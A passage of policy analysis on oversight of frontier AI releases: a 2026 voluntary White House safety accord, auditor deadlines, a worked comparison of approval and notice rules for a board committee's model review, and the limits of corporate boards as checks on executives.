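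The government announced no way to enforce the accord, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump, who described the commitments as "morally binding", praised the companies for policing themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, similarly summarizes the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The board would need legal authority from a source other than the accord to delay a release.

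In December each company agreed to hire its auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Each promised only to "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every date and still release several models before an auditor had reported on any of them.

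The accord also doesn't define an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality, for instance if one hired the firm that had designed its controls. Desai's own firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave this gap. Anthropic's policy is more specific, since a reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in the company and the trust must approve the choice.

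| Arrangement | What the body does | If it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release | Release goes ahead |
| Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board | Had to approve models above a threshold | No release |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Must approve | No release |
| Anthropic's board and trust, normally | Hear of the decision afterwards | Release goes ahead |
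| Anthropic's board and trust, if the case relies heavily on marginal risk | Must approve the risk report | No release |
| Board committee under the accord | Receives reports and oversees fixes | Release goes ahead |

### A 21-day review with a rival on day 10

Suppose a model is ready on day 0, the company's committee needs 21 days to review it, and a rival releases a similar model on day 10. The committee starts work at once and finds nothing that would justify a halt.

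Under an approval rule, the company can release the model on day 21, eleven days after its rival. The rival's launch doesn't change the rule, but from day 10 it gives management a strong reason to ask the committee to skip a step. Duball summarises a New York Times report of similar pressure at OpenAI. According to the report, which was based on company emails, executives called for faster model testing, and the tests then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

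Under a 14-day notice rule, the company can release the model on day 14, only four days after its rival, but the committee will have finished just two-thirds of its 21-day review. If a serious problem were equally likely to be found on any of the 21 days, a third of such problems would be found after the launch. The company could still restrict a hosted model on day 21, but if it had published the weights, the committee's finding would come too late.

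The committee could object on day 14 because it hadn't finished its review. If the company accepts that as a reason, the notice rule becomes an approval rule whenever the committee is busy. If the company doesn't, the committee has to allege a specific problem with the model based on partial evidence.

The third rule also has a 14-day wait, but the clock starts only when the file is complete, so the result depends on when the last document arrives. This assumes that the committee can read the other documents in the meantime and that a late document doesn't lengthen its review.

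| Rule | Earliest release | Days after the rival | Review finished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Day 21 | 11 | Yes |
| 14-day notice | Day 14 | 4 | No, 7 days short |
| 14-day notice, file complete on day 0 | Day 14 | 4 | No, 7 days short |
| 14-day notice, file complete on day 7 | Day 21 | 11 | Yes |
| 14-day notice, file complete on day 12 | Day 26 | 16 | Yes, 5 days early |

If the file is completed on day *c*, the company can launch on day *c* + 14, so the committee finishes in time only if *c* is at least 7. If *c* is greater than 7, the notice rule is slower than the approval rule, unless the committee can end the wait early, as the US merger agencies can. The launch date therefore depends partly on who decides that the file is complete. The committee could use that power to delay a launch by asking for more information, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide, while management could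 declare the file complete on day 0.

The rival's launch may also weaken the case for waiting, because holding back a second model prevents less harm if an equally dangerous one is already public. But the rival's model may have better safeguards, and two companies could each use the other's release to justify their own. Under Anthropic's policy, executives who relied heavily on the rival's launch to justify a release would need explicit approval from the board and the trust, which could easily take longer than their own decision. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announced the change and judged that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

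### What a committee lacks

An agency has its own experts. The FDA's drug programme has the equivalent of more than 5,000 full-time staff. A board committee has a few part-time directors, who mostly read test results from the employees whose work they are judging. An outside auditor helps, but the company chooses and pays the auditor. According to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, even an independent auditor may struggle because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

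Companies that give false information to the merger agencies or CFIUS can be fined. An executive who misleads a committee of the company's own board usually faces no such fine, so the board's main sanction is dismissal. OpenAI's directors tried this in November 2023, when they removed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. According to Hagey, one of their grievances was that Altman had told them the joint safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4, when it had approved only one.

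Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for the new board, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, and found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Even if WilmerHale is right, later directors have reason to doubt that they could dismiss a popular chief executive and keep their seats.

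At some companies, one person has enough votes to replace the directors. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he could vote out the members of a committee that blocked an important model there. OpenAI's committee is better protected because it belongs to the nonprofit and because two attorneys general can act if the company breaks its commitments.

The full board normally settles disputes between a committee and management, whereas a US merger agency that wants to block a deal must convince a judge. Shareholders can sue directors who ignore a major safety risk. In 2021, Boeing's directors settled such a suit over the 737 MAX for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. But the money went to Boeing, not to the victims' families, and the suit came after the crashes.

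Companies can provide some of these protections themselves. Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions on individual posts, has its own staff and is funded through a separate trust. *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026), written by a member of the board, considers what the board's experience implies for AI. A release committee with similar funding could hire its own testers. It could also start examining a model during training, before the company's own staff began to use it. Most of the bills in Congress would bring in an outside reviewer much later.
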